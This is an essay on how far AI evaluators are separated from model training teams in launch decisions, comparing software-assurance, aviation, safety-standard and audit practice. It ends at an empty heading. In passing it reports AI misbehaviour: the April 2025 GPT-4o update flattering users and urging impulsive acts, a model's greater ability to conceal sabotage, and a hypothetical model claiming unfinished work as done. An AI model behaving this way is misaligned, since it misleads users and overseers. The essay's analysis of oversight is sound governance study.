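# Independence of evaluators from model training teams in AI launch decisions

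## How an AI launch is decided and who judges the model

Before an AI company releases a new model or an update, it tests the model and someone decides whether it is ready. The training team builds the model and is responsible for delivering it. Evaluators are the people or groups that test the model and report whether it is fit to release. Their independence is the degree to which they are separate from the training team. Most evaluators work for the developer, but some work for government institutes or private research groups that developers invite in.

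Auditors, drug regulators, bank supervisors and aerospace engineers have debated for decades how independent reviewers should be from the work they review. AI developers have had much less time to consider this, and they still mostly set their own rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research non-profit METR, compares the published safety policies of twelve developers. All twelve policies provide for some internal or external oversight, but only nine set conditions under which the company would halt a launch.

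### The steps of a launch

A language model starts with pre-training, in which the developer trains it on a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the result into a product. OpenAI described how it does this for ChatGPT in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff first fine-tune the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then run reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them, and training shifts the model towards answers that score well. The training team sets the signals' relative weights, which shape how the finished model behaves.

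Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points. Engineers also test many small changes separately before combining them, so a company may have many versions to choose from. The version it proposes to launch is called the release candidate. The New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) found in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that, for one ChatGPT update in 2025, staff used scores on intelligence and safety tests to narrow many versions to a handful, then compared those on real users. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, evaluates several snapshots of a model. Its Responsible Scaling Officer then judges the model's risks, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary of the process.

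The tests on a candidate differ in kind and in force. In 2025 OpenAI sorted its own into four groups:

- Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality.
- Safety evaluations check mainly for harm that a malicious user could do with the model. These form a launch gate, meaning that a candidate has to pass them.
- In expert testing, which the staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk with the model at length.
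- A/B tests give the candidate to a small share of users and compare their ratings and usage with those of everyone else.

In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) assigned catastrophic risk measurement to a preparedness team and model robustness to its safety and alignment researchers. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded the preparedness team. OpenAI disputes this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

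Someone then has to summarise the results, and someone has to decide whether to launch. For severe risks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns the summary to a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, who also recommend safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The company began rewriting the framework in August 2026. By November it had divided a model's life into research, internal use and external release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). For major launches, the developer also publishes its test results in a document called a system card.

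The training team's interests can influence several of these steps, beginning with the choice of tests. Deciding which tests can block a launch settles much of the outcome before anyone runs them. In spring 2025, OpenAI was already measuring hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress over time, and a bad score would not usually have blocked a launch.

When a company picks the checkpoint that scores best among many, the score overstates how good that checkpoint is, because luck and the quirks of the test contributed to it. Evaluators may also examine one version while the company ships another. When the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cut its testing time, the company defended itself by pointing to tests on "near final" models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. How reassuring those tests are depends on what changed afterwards.

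Evaluation results are often ambiguous, and the decision then depends on how someone interprets them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves whether a model has crossed a danger threshold to "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported increases in some misaligned behaviours, including a greater ability to conceal sabotage, and concluded that none was large enough to affect its deployment assessment. That conclusion may well have been right, but the company that found the increases and judged their size also wanted to sell the model.

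The launch date limits how long evaluators can test a model. The testers in the Financial Times report had days, sometimes less than a week, while those who tested GPT-4 in 2023 had six months. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute estimated that its quickest tier of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and that its most thorough tier takes several weeks. By those estimates, less than a week is too short to run, check and report even the quickest tier.

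### Why separate the judge from the builder

The simplest argument for separating evaluators from the training team is that the training team wants the model to launch. The AI Security Institute argued that outside evaluators often carry more weight because they have no conflict of interest, and it extended the point to the choice of which risks to examine. Even an honest team that has spent months on an update and has a deadline to meet will find it easy to attribute an odd result to noise.

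A second argument for independence is that a builder who knows the tests can tune the model to them, even without meaning to. If the team keeps making changes and retaining those that raise the scores, the model becomes good at the tests, and the scores become much less useful for predicting how it will behave elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers guard against this by adjusting a model on one set of tasks and taking the final measurement on another. The AI Security Institute applies the same rule to its own evaluators. They work out how to get the best performance from a model on one set of tasks and score it on another, because using the same tasks for both can exaggerate what the model can do. This separation is hard to maintain when one team controls both sets.

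However, the team that builds a model knows it best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, holds that outside assessment can complement but not replace internal safety processes, since internal teams have "deep knowledge of their systems and development processes". It adds that an outsider who wants to repeat a developer's test may need a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, including exact prompts and scoring rules, and that these are often difficult to obtain. The Forum's members have an obvious stake in the conclusion, but the point about knowledge is sound. Someone close to the work can spot a fault while it is easy to fix, whereas a distant evaluator may find it in the last week before launch, when the only remedy is to delay the launch.

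The two sides are partly talking about different things. What evaluators know depends on what they can see and whom they can ask, while their motives depend on whom they report to. A company could in principle seat evaluators next to the training team, show them everything and have them report to someone with no stake in the launch date. Events at OpenAI in April 2025 show why both knowledge and motive matter.

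### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model when about 500 million people used the service each week. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tried it alone. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency of a model to please the user at the expense of honesty. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive acts.

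Most of the evidence before launch was favourable. The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related subjects such as emotional reliance, but had not yet added any of that work to the process. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

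The expert testers were uneasy, but accounts differ on how clearly they said so. According to OpenAI, some testers indicated that the model "felt" slightly off, some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The reporters' sources are unnamed, while OpenAI was explaining its own mistake and had some reason to describe the warning as vague. If the employees are right, the testers had identified the problem and lacked only a measurement of it.

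OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' subjective doubts were enough on their own to withhold an update with good evaluations and A/B test results, and it chose to launch. Its post-mortem attributes the launch decision to "we" and names no one. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and by then he and the product team treated the rate at which people returned to the chatbot as an important measure of success.

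The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It restored GG, a version from late March that was itself one of the updates chief executive Sam Altman had called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI kept GG because going further back would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. This was the second time in a week that OpenAI had put measured gains ahead of a fault in behaviour.

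OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer post-mortem on 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, and to block on qualitative signals even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, try an "alpha" phase with volunteer users in some cases, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

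More independent evaluators might not have prevented this. They were not needed to raise the alarm, because model designers inside OpenAI who knew how ChatGPT was supposed to sound did so, which supports the argument from the builder's knowledge. An outside evaluator would probably never have seen the update. OpenAI reserved external red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, for frontier models and risky new products, and it regarded this release as fairly subtle. An independent team that ran the same offline evaluations would have got the same reassuring scores.

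Independence could have helped with the A/B test. Training had rewarded the model for thumbs-ups, which OpenAI's A/B tests also count, so users' approval was weak evidence that the update was good. An evaluator who chose the measures separately from the training team would have had reason to discount the result, or to look for a measure that training had not rewarded. Such an evaluator might also have asked for a sycophancy test, since OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

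The larger gap was in authority, because the people responsible for the product could go ahead over the testers' objections. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. A veto, meaning a power to stop a launch that its supporters cannot override, would have let the testers stop this one, though it is less certain that they would have used it. A writer at the newsletter Interconnects pointed out that odd models are common in development, that testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad, and that a company checks something like hundreds of signals before a release. An evaluator who stopped every launch that felt slightly off would not keep the power for long. OpenAI's promises address this part of the problem by changing what kind of evidence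 can block a launch, but they leave open who has the power to block it.

A few months later, in an August 2025 memo, OpenAI merged the testers on its Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers, into the larger Post Training team and had them report to that team's lead, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025). The change may give the group more influence while a model is still being developed, but the next objection of this kind will go first to the person in charge of the work it concerns.

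### What any arrangement has to settle

Specialists in software assurance distinguish technical, managerial and financial independence, and an evaluator can have one without the others. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, began working inside OpenAI in November 2026 on terms that illustrate this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a team of six with four months to work and access to selected unreleased models, checkpoints and training data. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreement but judged that it fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September.

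For any evaluator, inside the company or outside it, the same practical questions come up:

- To whom does the evaluator report, and does that person also answer for the launch?
- Who pays the evaluator, and who decides on a promotion or the next contract?
- What can the evaluator see beyond the finished model?
- Can the evaluator stop a launch, or only advise against it?
- How long does the evaluator have, and what happens to the launch date if the tests run late?
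- Whom may the evaluator tell if the company launches anyway?

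## Reporting lines: how far evaluators sit from the training team

An "independent" evaluator can be a colleague at the next desk or a firm in another country. Software engineers faced this ambiguity long before AI developers did, because governments and manufacturers were hiring one team to check programs that another had written. This checking, called verification and validation, establishes whether software meets its specification and does what its users need. IEEE (2005), the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, defined independence for this work in an annex to its Standard 1012. The annex is non-binding guidance, and IEEE (2025) has since issued a newer edition of the standard. The definitions suit AI launches because they separate aspects of independence that an organisation chart combines.

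### Three kinds of independence

Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development and use their own test tools. They work out for themselves what problem the software should solve and how it solves it. They may share a simulator that would cost too much to build twice, but they first check it for errors that could mask faults in the software. IEEE's reason for this separation is that people close to a solution overlook its subtler faults.

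Managerial independence means that responsibility for the checking lies outside both the development group and the managers of the programme. The checkers choose which parts to examine, which methods to use and when to do the work. They send their findings to the developers and the programme managers at the same time, without prior approval from anyone in development. Simultaneous delivery would prevent a training team from spending a week reinterpreting a bad result before the company's leaders heard of it.

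Financial independence means someone outside development controls the evaluators' budget. Otherwise, a development team that is running late can take the evaluators' money or staff to fix its own problems, leaving the evaluation unfinished.

IEEE graded five common arrangements on these three measures:

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
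| Classical | A separate organisation, typically another supplier | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the lead contractor, which also does some or all of the development | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not the people who built the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
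| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who sit with the development team and attend its reviews | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The term "embedded" in the last row has a different meaning in the AI debate of 2026. In IEEE's usage, embedded checkers are the least separate from the development group. The group assigns the staff, who mainly confirm that it follows its own procedures and are not asked to run independent tests. In the AI debate, an embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the developer's offices and systems, as Apollo Research does at OpenAI. That is closer to IEEE's integrated form, at least to the extent that Apollo controls its own budget and choice of tests.

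Most evaluators at AI companies fit the form of independence that IEEE calls "internal". IEEE objects that the checkers may share the assumptions that hid an error from the developers, that colleagues may discourage them from testing too hard, and that the development group controls the budget. The advantage is that the checkers know the system or can ask someone who does. IEEE considered the form suitable where nobody has specified how much independence the work needs and where knowledge of the system matters more than objectivity.

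IEEE expected more independence for the most dangerous software. Its standard sorts software into four integrity levels, based on how bad an error would be and how likely the conditions are in which it would matter. Regulations generally require the classical form at the top level, which covers loss of life and major social or financial loss. IEEE thought the modified form was appropriate one level down.

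### How other industries scale separation with risk

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe accept a guidance document called DO-178C as a way to show that airborne software is fit to fly. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect of a failure and attaches a list of objectives to each. Some objectives require independence, which means that the person who checks an item cannot be the person who produced it. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, from a company that sells testing tools, gives one set of counts, and a second set also circulates widely:

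| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence (Rapita Systems) | With independence (other common count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counts differ by three at every level from A to D. DO-178C has three objectives on dealing with the certifying authority, which apply at all four levels, and including them would produce the higher figures. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper from another tool vendor, doesn't list them among the objectives that need independence, so the lower count is probably right. On either count, independence applies to more than 40 per cent of the objectives at Level A and to less than 20 per cent at Level D.

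According to LDRA's summary of an official discussion paper, independence requires only that a different person or tool do the checking. The checker doesn't need a separate reporting line or company. The aim is to stop one misreading of a requirement from entering both the program and its test. Programmers therefore may not write tests of the detailed requirements behind their own code, but they may write tests of the broader requirements, because more people have usually worked on those.

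An AI company could adopt this rule without moving anyone to another department. The rule would have barred the engineers who added the thumbs-up reward signal to GPT-4o from writing the tests of its effect. But aviation can rely on such light separation inside the company partly because an outside certifying authority reviews the evidence and decides whether to approve the software. An AI developer that adopted only the internal rule would lack that outside review.

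IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as the automatic shutdown at a chemical plant, requires separation further up the organisation chart. An assessor judges whether the system will reduce risk as much as it needs to. According to The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), the assessor examines whether the system meets its requirements and whether those requirements were complete and sufficient. The assessor then recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. An assessor with that brief would have reported the lack of a sycophancy test in OpenAI's launch process as a finding in its own right, even though the model passed every test in that process.

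How separate the assessor must be depends on the safety integrity level, a scale from 1 to 4 for how much the plant relies on the system. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, from an industrial automation company that sells such assessments, sets out the minimum in the 2010 edition:

- At level 1, an independent person can do the assessment.
- At level 2, an independent person is acceptable but an independent department is preferable.
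- At level 3, an independent department is acceptable but an independent organisation is preferable.
- At level 4, only an independent organisation will do.

*Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) adapted the scheme for American mines. It defines an independent person as someone with no activities or direct responsibilities in the phase of work being assessed, and an independent department as one separate from the departments that have such activities or responsibilities.

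The IEC (1997) text of the standard lists four factors that should push a company towards the more separate option at the middle levels: little experience with similar designs, greater complexity, novelty in the design or technology, and a lack of standard features. A new frontier model has all four. The text also includes a parallel scale based on consequences, which calls for an independent organisation when a system's failure could kill very many people. Companies could go below the recommended level if they recorded their reasons, a practice that AI developers could easily copy.

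IEC is less strict than IEEE about who decides what to test. IEC has the assessors and the managers responsible for the work approve the assessment plan together, whereas IEEE leaves the choice to the checkers alone. Joint approval gives the people being assessed some influence over what the assessment covers, but it may also produce a better plan, because they know where the system is fragile.

IEC also accepts an internal body as an independent organisation if its management and resources are separate from those of the main development. Omron, which makes industrial control equipment, was still telling customers this in 2025. Under the same note, a small company may have to look outside the company even for an independent person.

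These scales assume that engineers can say in advance how a system might fail and how badly. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that this holds for nuclear plants and aircraft but not for frontier AI, because its abilities are general and it works in open-ended settings. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that the safety practices emerging at AI developers often fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it. So nobody can simply look up a model's integrity level in a table. That is a weak argument for less separation between evaluators and the training team, though, since IEC treats unfamiliarity as a reason for more separation.

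### Where AI companies put their evaluators

Google DeepMind's technical reports on the Gemini models, beginning in 2023, make an unusually explicit distinction between development evaluations, which the model team uses throughout training to improve the model, and assurance evaluations, which a group outside that team runs to inform release decisions. The assurance group withholds its prompts from the model team and shares only general findings, so that the team cannot train the model towards the answers.

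This gives the assurance group a good deal of technical independence and some managerial independence. It remains internal in IEEE's sense, because one company employs both groups and sets both budgets. The hidden prompts are the valuable part of the design because they protect the measurement even if the two groups are in daily contact.

Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team, announced in January 2024, looks for ways the company's own alignment methods and evaluations could fail. When Anthropic published a pilot report in 2025 on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, it released the team's review alongside an outside review by METR. Publishing the internal review was useful because readers could compare the two. The team also does alignment research, so it has a stake in both the field and the company whose work it reviews.

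Another Anthropic group, the Frontier Red Team, tests models for dangerous capabilities. Fortune reported in 2025 that it sat in the policy division. A team there reports to someone who is not responsible for delivering the model, which is the main benefit a reporting line can provide. However, the team may find it harder to get the attention of the people who train the model.

OpenAI has changed its arrangements repeatedly. It set up the Preparedness team in late 2023 under Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor, and reassigned him to other research in July 2024. It dissolved two other safety groups that year: Superalignment, which worked on controlling future systems, in May, and AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were, in October. At the end of 2025, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness within its Safety Systems group. Since the disputed report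 of the team's disbanding in August 2026, public sources have not established who oversees each part of its work.

Each of these changes may have had a good reason, but together they show that a company's leaders can redraw reporting lines whenever they like. IEEE's grades do not capture this weakness of internal evaluation. An evaluator who has had several bosses in three years has little reason to expect any reporting line to protect them. The 2025 transfer of the Model Behavior testers to post-training fits the same pattern.

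The other large developers have published less about who sits where:

- Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) has research or product teams review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed. A leadership team then approves the release, demands further safeguards or asks for more testing.
- Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) sends the test results and a recommendation to the executives in charge of AI governance. It also places the process under the company's internal audit and board oversight, which a long-established public company already had.
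- xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) assigns named "risk owners" to particular risks. Naming an owner makes someone accountable, but an owner who is also responsible for reducing a risk is not independent when judging whether it is low enough.

### The three lines model

Large companies outside AI have a standard way to arrange these roles, called the Three Lines Model. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the auditors' professional body, last revised it in 2020. The first line is the people who run the business and manage its risks day to day. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists who advise, monitor and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their work properly and answers to the board instead of the executives.

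In an AI company, the training team belongs to the first line. Evaluators who test release candidates and question the training team's conclusions would normally belong to the second line. Internal auditors would examine whether the company ran the tests its policy requires, whether the evaluators had enough time, and whether the summary decision-makers received matched the test results. They would not usually test models themselves.

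Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, he later argued that developers should have a third line. He reasons that directors depend on executives for information about risks, and that internal auditors could tell them when a safety process is documented but mostly not followed. Employees could also take concerns to the auditors. Both roles require access to internal records and test results, including unflattering ones.

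One serious objection is that a sound process can produce a bad model. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) warned that checking the development process without a detailed technical review of the product does not guarantee quality. In April 2025, an auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI completed every required test of the GPT-4o update, and the model would have been just as sycophantic. Internal audit needs capable evaluators in the second line and cannot replace them.

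The other objection comes from banking, which adopted three lines early. In 2013, after the financial crisis, the British Parliament's Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the arrangement had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities had blurred between the lines, and the staff who brought in revenue had more status than those who were supposed to restrain them. A company that releases AI models faces the same imbalance. Even if it formally separates the three lines, the training team still has more prestige than the evaluators, and often more computing power.

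### One team in three places

Suppose a developer has twelve evaluators. They write their own test questions, keep them from the training team, run the tests on the company's shared computers, and have two weeks with each release candidate. In the second week, they find that the new model sometimes claims to have finished work it has not done. The head of training believes badly worded prompts explain the result. What happens next depends a good deal on where the evaluators sit in the reporting structure.

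Evaluators who report to the head of training keep much of their technical independence, because they still have their own test questions and did not build the model. They have almost no managerial independence. If the head of training doubts a finding, he or she reads the report first and can tell them to spend the days left before launch on something else. They also lack financial independence, since the head of training can lend some of them to a struggling training run. The advantage of this arrangement is that evaluators can talk directly to the engineers who made the relevant change, and the fault may be fixed within days.

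Moving the evaluation team under a chief of safety barely changes its technical independence. Its managerial independence improves, but how much depends on who the safety chief reports to. If the chiefs of safety and training both report to a head of research who has promised a launch date, their disagreements will be decided by someone under the same pressure to launch. Financial independence improves if safety has its own budget, though the evaluators still have to wait their turn for shared computers.

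Reporting to a safety chief separates evaluators from the training team, but it can leave them judging their own department's work. Safety groups at AI companies often build safeguards, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and the evaluators may then have to test those safeguards. A company can deal with this by separating the people who build safeguards from those who test them, and by having someone other than the safety chief sign the report on the safeguards.

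Evaluators have the most managerial and financial independence when they report to a committee of the board. The committee approves the team's plan and budget, receives its findings at the same time as the executives, and has no product to deliver. The team might even count as an independent organisation on the IEC's terms, provided that its management and resources are actually separate. Its technical independence does not necessarily increase, because the evaluators may still use the developer's tools and share its assumptions, and so miss the same faults. Engineers also tend to speak more carefully to people who report to the board, so the evaluators may learn less from them. Directors who meet only a few times a year are also poorly placed to settle detailed disputes during testing, such as one over prompt wording.

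A mixed arrangement looks better than any of the three. The evaluators could work near the training team and report to a safety chief who does not build the safeguards they test. The committee could approve the evaluators' budget and receive their findings unedited.

### Evidence on whether distance helps

NASA has the longest experience of putting software checkers outside the projects they check. It opened a facility for this work in Fairmont, West Virginia, in 1993, after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and recommendations from outside reviewers. According to NASA's software handbook, problems on the shuttle and the International Space Station came to light well into operations, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. New analysts with new tools and methods then found further issues that could have had severe consequences, including for the crew.

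This is evidence for a fresh look, but it comes from the programme whose value is in question. It also doesn't separate the effects of the different kinds of independence. Another team with new tools might have found many of the same faults while reporting to the project's own managers, in which case technical independence would explain those finds. The shuttle review gives a better argument for the other two kinds. In its chapter on independent checking, published by the National Academies Press, the reviewers observed that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut back the checking just when large changes make it more necessary. A separate budget protects against such cuts in a way that new tools do not.

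Evidence that organisational structure affects software quality comes from Microsoft. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) studied Windows Vista, which had more than 3,400 separate program files and over 50 million lines of code. They used the company's organisation chart and its record of code changes to build eight measures, including how many engineers had worked on a file, how many of those had since left, and how widely the work was spread across the company. They then tested how well the measures predicted which files would be prone to failure after release. They fitted a statistical model to two-thirds of the files and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 50 random splits.

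The organisational measures predicted failure-prone files better than any of the technical ones. About 86 per cent of the files they flagged were failure-prone, and they flagged 84 per cent of all the failure-prone files. The corresponding figures were about 79 and 80 per cent for the amount of recent change in the code, and 84 and 54 per cent for test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run.

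Files had more quality problems when responsibility for them was scattered across the organisation, which suggests that distance between people who must coordinate is harmful. This gives some support to keeping evaluators close to the training team, but the study measured the people who changed the code, not the people who judged it. A company can keep its builders close together and its evaluators apart. The study also covers only one product at one company, and difficult files may attract more engineers because they are difficult. The safest finding to apply elsewhere is the narrow one that an organisation chart contains information about quality that the usual technical measures miss.

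The strongest evidence against distant approval comes from DORA, a research programme that surveys software professionals about how they work. *Accelerate* (2018), by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, used four years of DORA data, more than 23,000 responses, to compare teams that needed approval from an outside body, such as a senior manager or a change board, with teams that relied on review by colleagues or had no approval process. Teams that needed outside approval tended to deliver more slowly, release less often and take longer to recover from failures, but outside approval had no correlation with the share of changes that failed. DORA's 2019 report, from roughly 1,000 respondents, found that organisations with such heavy approval processes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, and again found no sign that they had fewer failed changes.

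These surveys rely on what people report about their own teams, and they cannot show causation. An organisation may impose a change board because its software is already fragile. Even so, the pattern is plausible. A change board typically approves dozens of items in a meeting based on descriptions of work it had no part in, so it adds delay and contributes little knowledge.

Whether this applies to AI launches depends on what the outsiders do. Unlike a change board, evaluators run the model, often for days, and can discover things its builders did not know. The kind of failure also differs. DORA counts a change as failed when it degrades the service and someone has to repair or reverse it, which works well when faults are obvious, but a model that subtly encourages a user's delusions may never be counted. Some launches also cannot be reversed as the GPT-4o update was, because a developer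 that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot take them back.

For small and frequent updates, the DORA result deserves more weight. If a company sent every adjustment to a remote committee, releases would probably slow down and the committee would probably get used to approving whatever it received. Engineers would also have an incentive to bundle changes, which makes it harder to trace a fault to its cause, as OpenAI found when several individually promising changes combined badly. Following IEC's approach, a company could have a colleague from outside the project evaluate routine changes, and a separate department or organisation evaluate new models and unfamiliar methods. The weak point is deciding which changes are routine, since OpenAI considered the GPT-4o update fairly subtle.

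## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A separate reporting line gives evaluators little protection if the people who want the launch still choose them and set their pay. Companies have paid the financial auditors, pollution inspectors and credit rating agencies that judged them, and researchers have measured how this affected their findings. Some of the inspectors reported false numbers. But people who are trying to be accurate also lean towards the side that hired them, which is harder to prevent.

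### How taking a side affects honest judgement

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' case files. They led each expert to believe they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. The sides were assigned at random, so without bias the two groups should have given similar scores.

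The experts scored each offender on two common measures of risk. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised requires judgements about traits such as lack of remorse, while the Static-99R relies mostly on facts in the record, such as age and earlier convictions. Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The gap was as large as 0.85 standard deviations on the psychopathy checklist. If scores follow a normal distribution, a gap of that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time, instead of half. The gap was smaller on the Static-99R, which leaves less room for interpretation.

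AI evaluations also vary in how much interpretation they require. Counting how many mathematics problems a model solves requires little, but Anthropic had to interpret much more when it judged that the increases in misaligned behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 were too small to affect its deployment assessment. Who hires the evaluator probably matters most for judgements of this second kind, which are also the ones that decide difficult launches.

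In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) examined whether people know that they are biased. Participants estimated the value of a fictional company, some as the buyer's auditor and some as the seller's. The researchers compared their public estimates with private ones made when they had a clear incentive to be accurate. The private estimates were biased in the same direction as the public ones, which suggests that the participants believed their own reports.

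*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) reports two experiments from this line of research. In one, the sellers' auditors gave estimates about 30 per cent higher than those of the buyers' auditors. In the other, 139 auditors at a large accounting firm judged five ambiguous cases. Those who imagined working for the company under audit were on average 30 per cent more likely to approve its accounting than those who imagined working for another company that did business with it.

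The auditors in these experiments had no real client and no fee at stake, so an actual employer or a contract worth renewing could well have a stronger effect. But real auditors have reputations and licences to protect, which the experiments left out. The results suggest that penalties for lying will miss much of the problem, because auditors who believe their own biased reports do not expect to be punished for them.

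### The rules for auditors after Enron

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year, after admitting that its accounts had overstated its profits and understated its debts. The United States Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay for their own audits, but the act restricts their other dealings with auditors and forbids executives to pressure the auditors. The European Union has applied stricter rules to audits of listed companies, banks and insurers since 2016.

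| Subject | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Other services for an audit client | Bans eight kinds, including bookkeeping, valuation and the design of financial computer systems; the audit committee must approve most others | Bans a longer list and caps fees for the rest at 70 per cent of the average audit fee over the previous three years |
| Rotation of partners | The lead and reviewing partners leave the audit after five years | Key partners leave after seven years |
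| Rotation of firms | None | The firm leaves after ten years; member states may allow up to 20 with a public tender, or 24 with joint auditors |
| Joining the client | One year must pass before a member of the audit team becomes a top executive or finance officer there, or the firm cannot do the audit | Key partners wait two years before taking a senior management post |
| Appointment | An audit committee of independent directors hires the auditor and sets the fee | Shareholders appoint the auditor after a recommendation from the audit committee |

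The appointment rule would be the easiest for an AI developer to copy. A chief executive who can choose an outside evaluator and negotiate its fee has more control over that evaluator than the chief executive of an American listed company has over its auditor. A board committee with no executives on it could choose the evaluator and negotiate the fee instead, without any new law.

Rotation costs more because a new auditor has to learn the company from the beginning. In a 2003 study of compulsory audit firm rotation, the US General Accounting Office reported that nearly all large audit firms expected first-year audits to cost over 20 per cent more. New AI evaluators would also need time to learn a developer's tools and training methods, and they might have only weeks before a launch.

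Whether selling other services corrupts an audit is less clear. *Do Non-audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) studied 1,158 American companies in financial distress. It found no significant association between how much auditors earned from other services and their willingness to issue a going-concern opinion, a public warning that the client may not survive the next year. The researchers attributed this to auditors having more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than from an angry client.

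Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found the opposite in the same year, using a different measure. Among more than 3,000 companies, those that bought more non-audit services showed more signs of managing their reported earnings. Neither study could assign fees at random, so the companies that bought more services may have differed in other ways. A going-concern decision is also unusually visible, because everyone finds out if a company that received no warning goes bankrupt.

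Even if DeFond and colleagues were right about auditors, their explanation applies less well to AI evaluators. Investors can sue an auditor over a bad audit, and an auditor can lose its licence. AI evaluators have so far faced little of either threat. If an evaluator underestimates a model's tendency to deceive, the error may go unnoticed for months and may be impossible to separate from the effects of later changes to the model.

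### The Gujarat experiment

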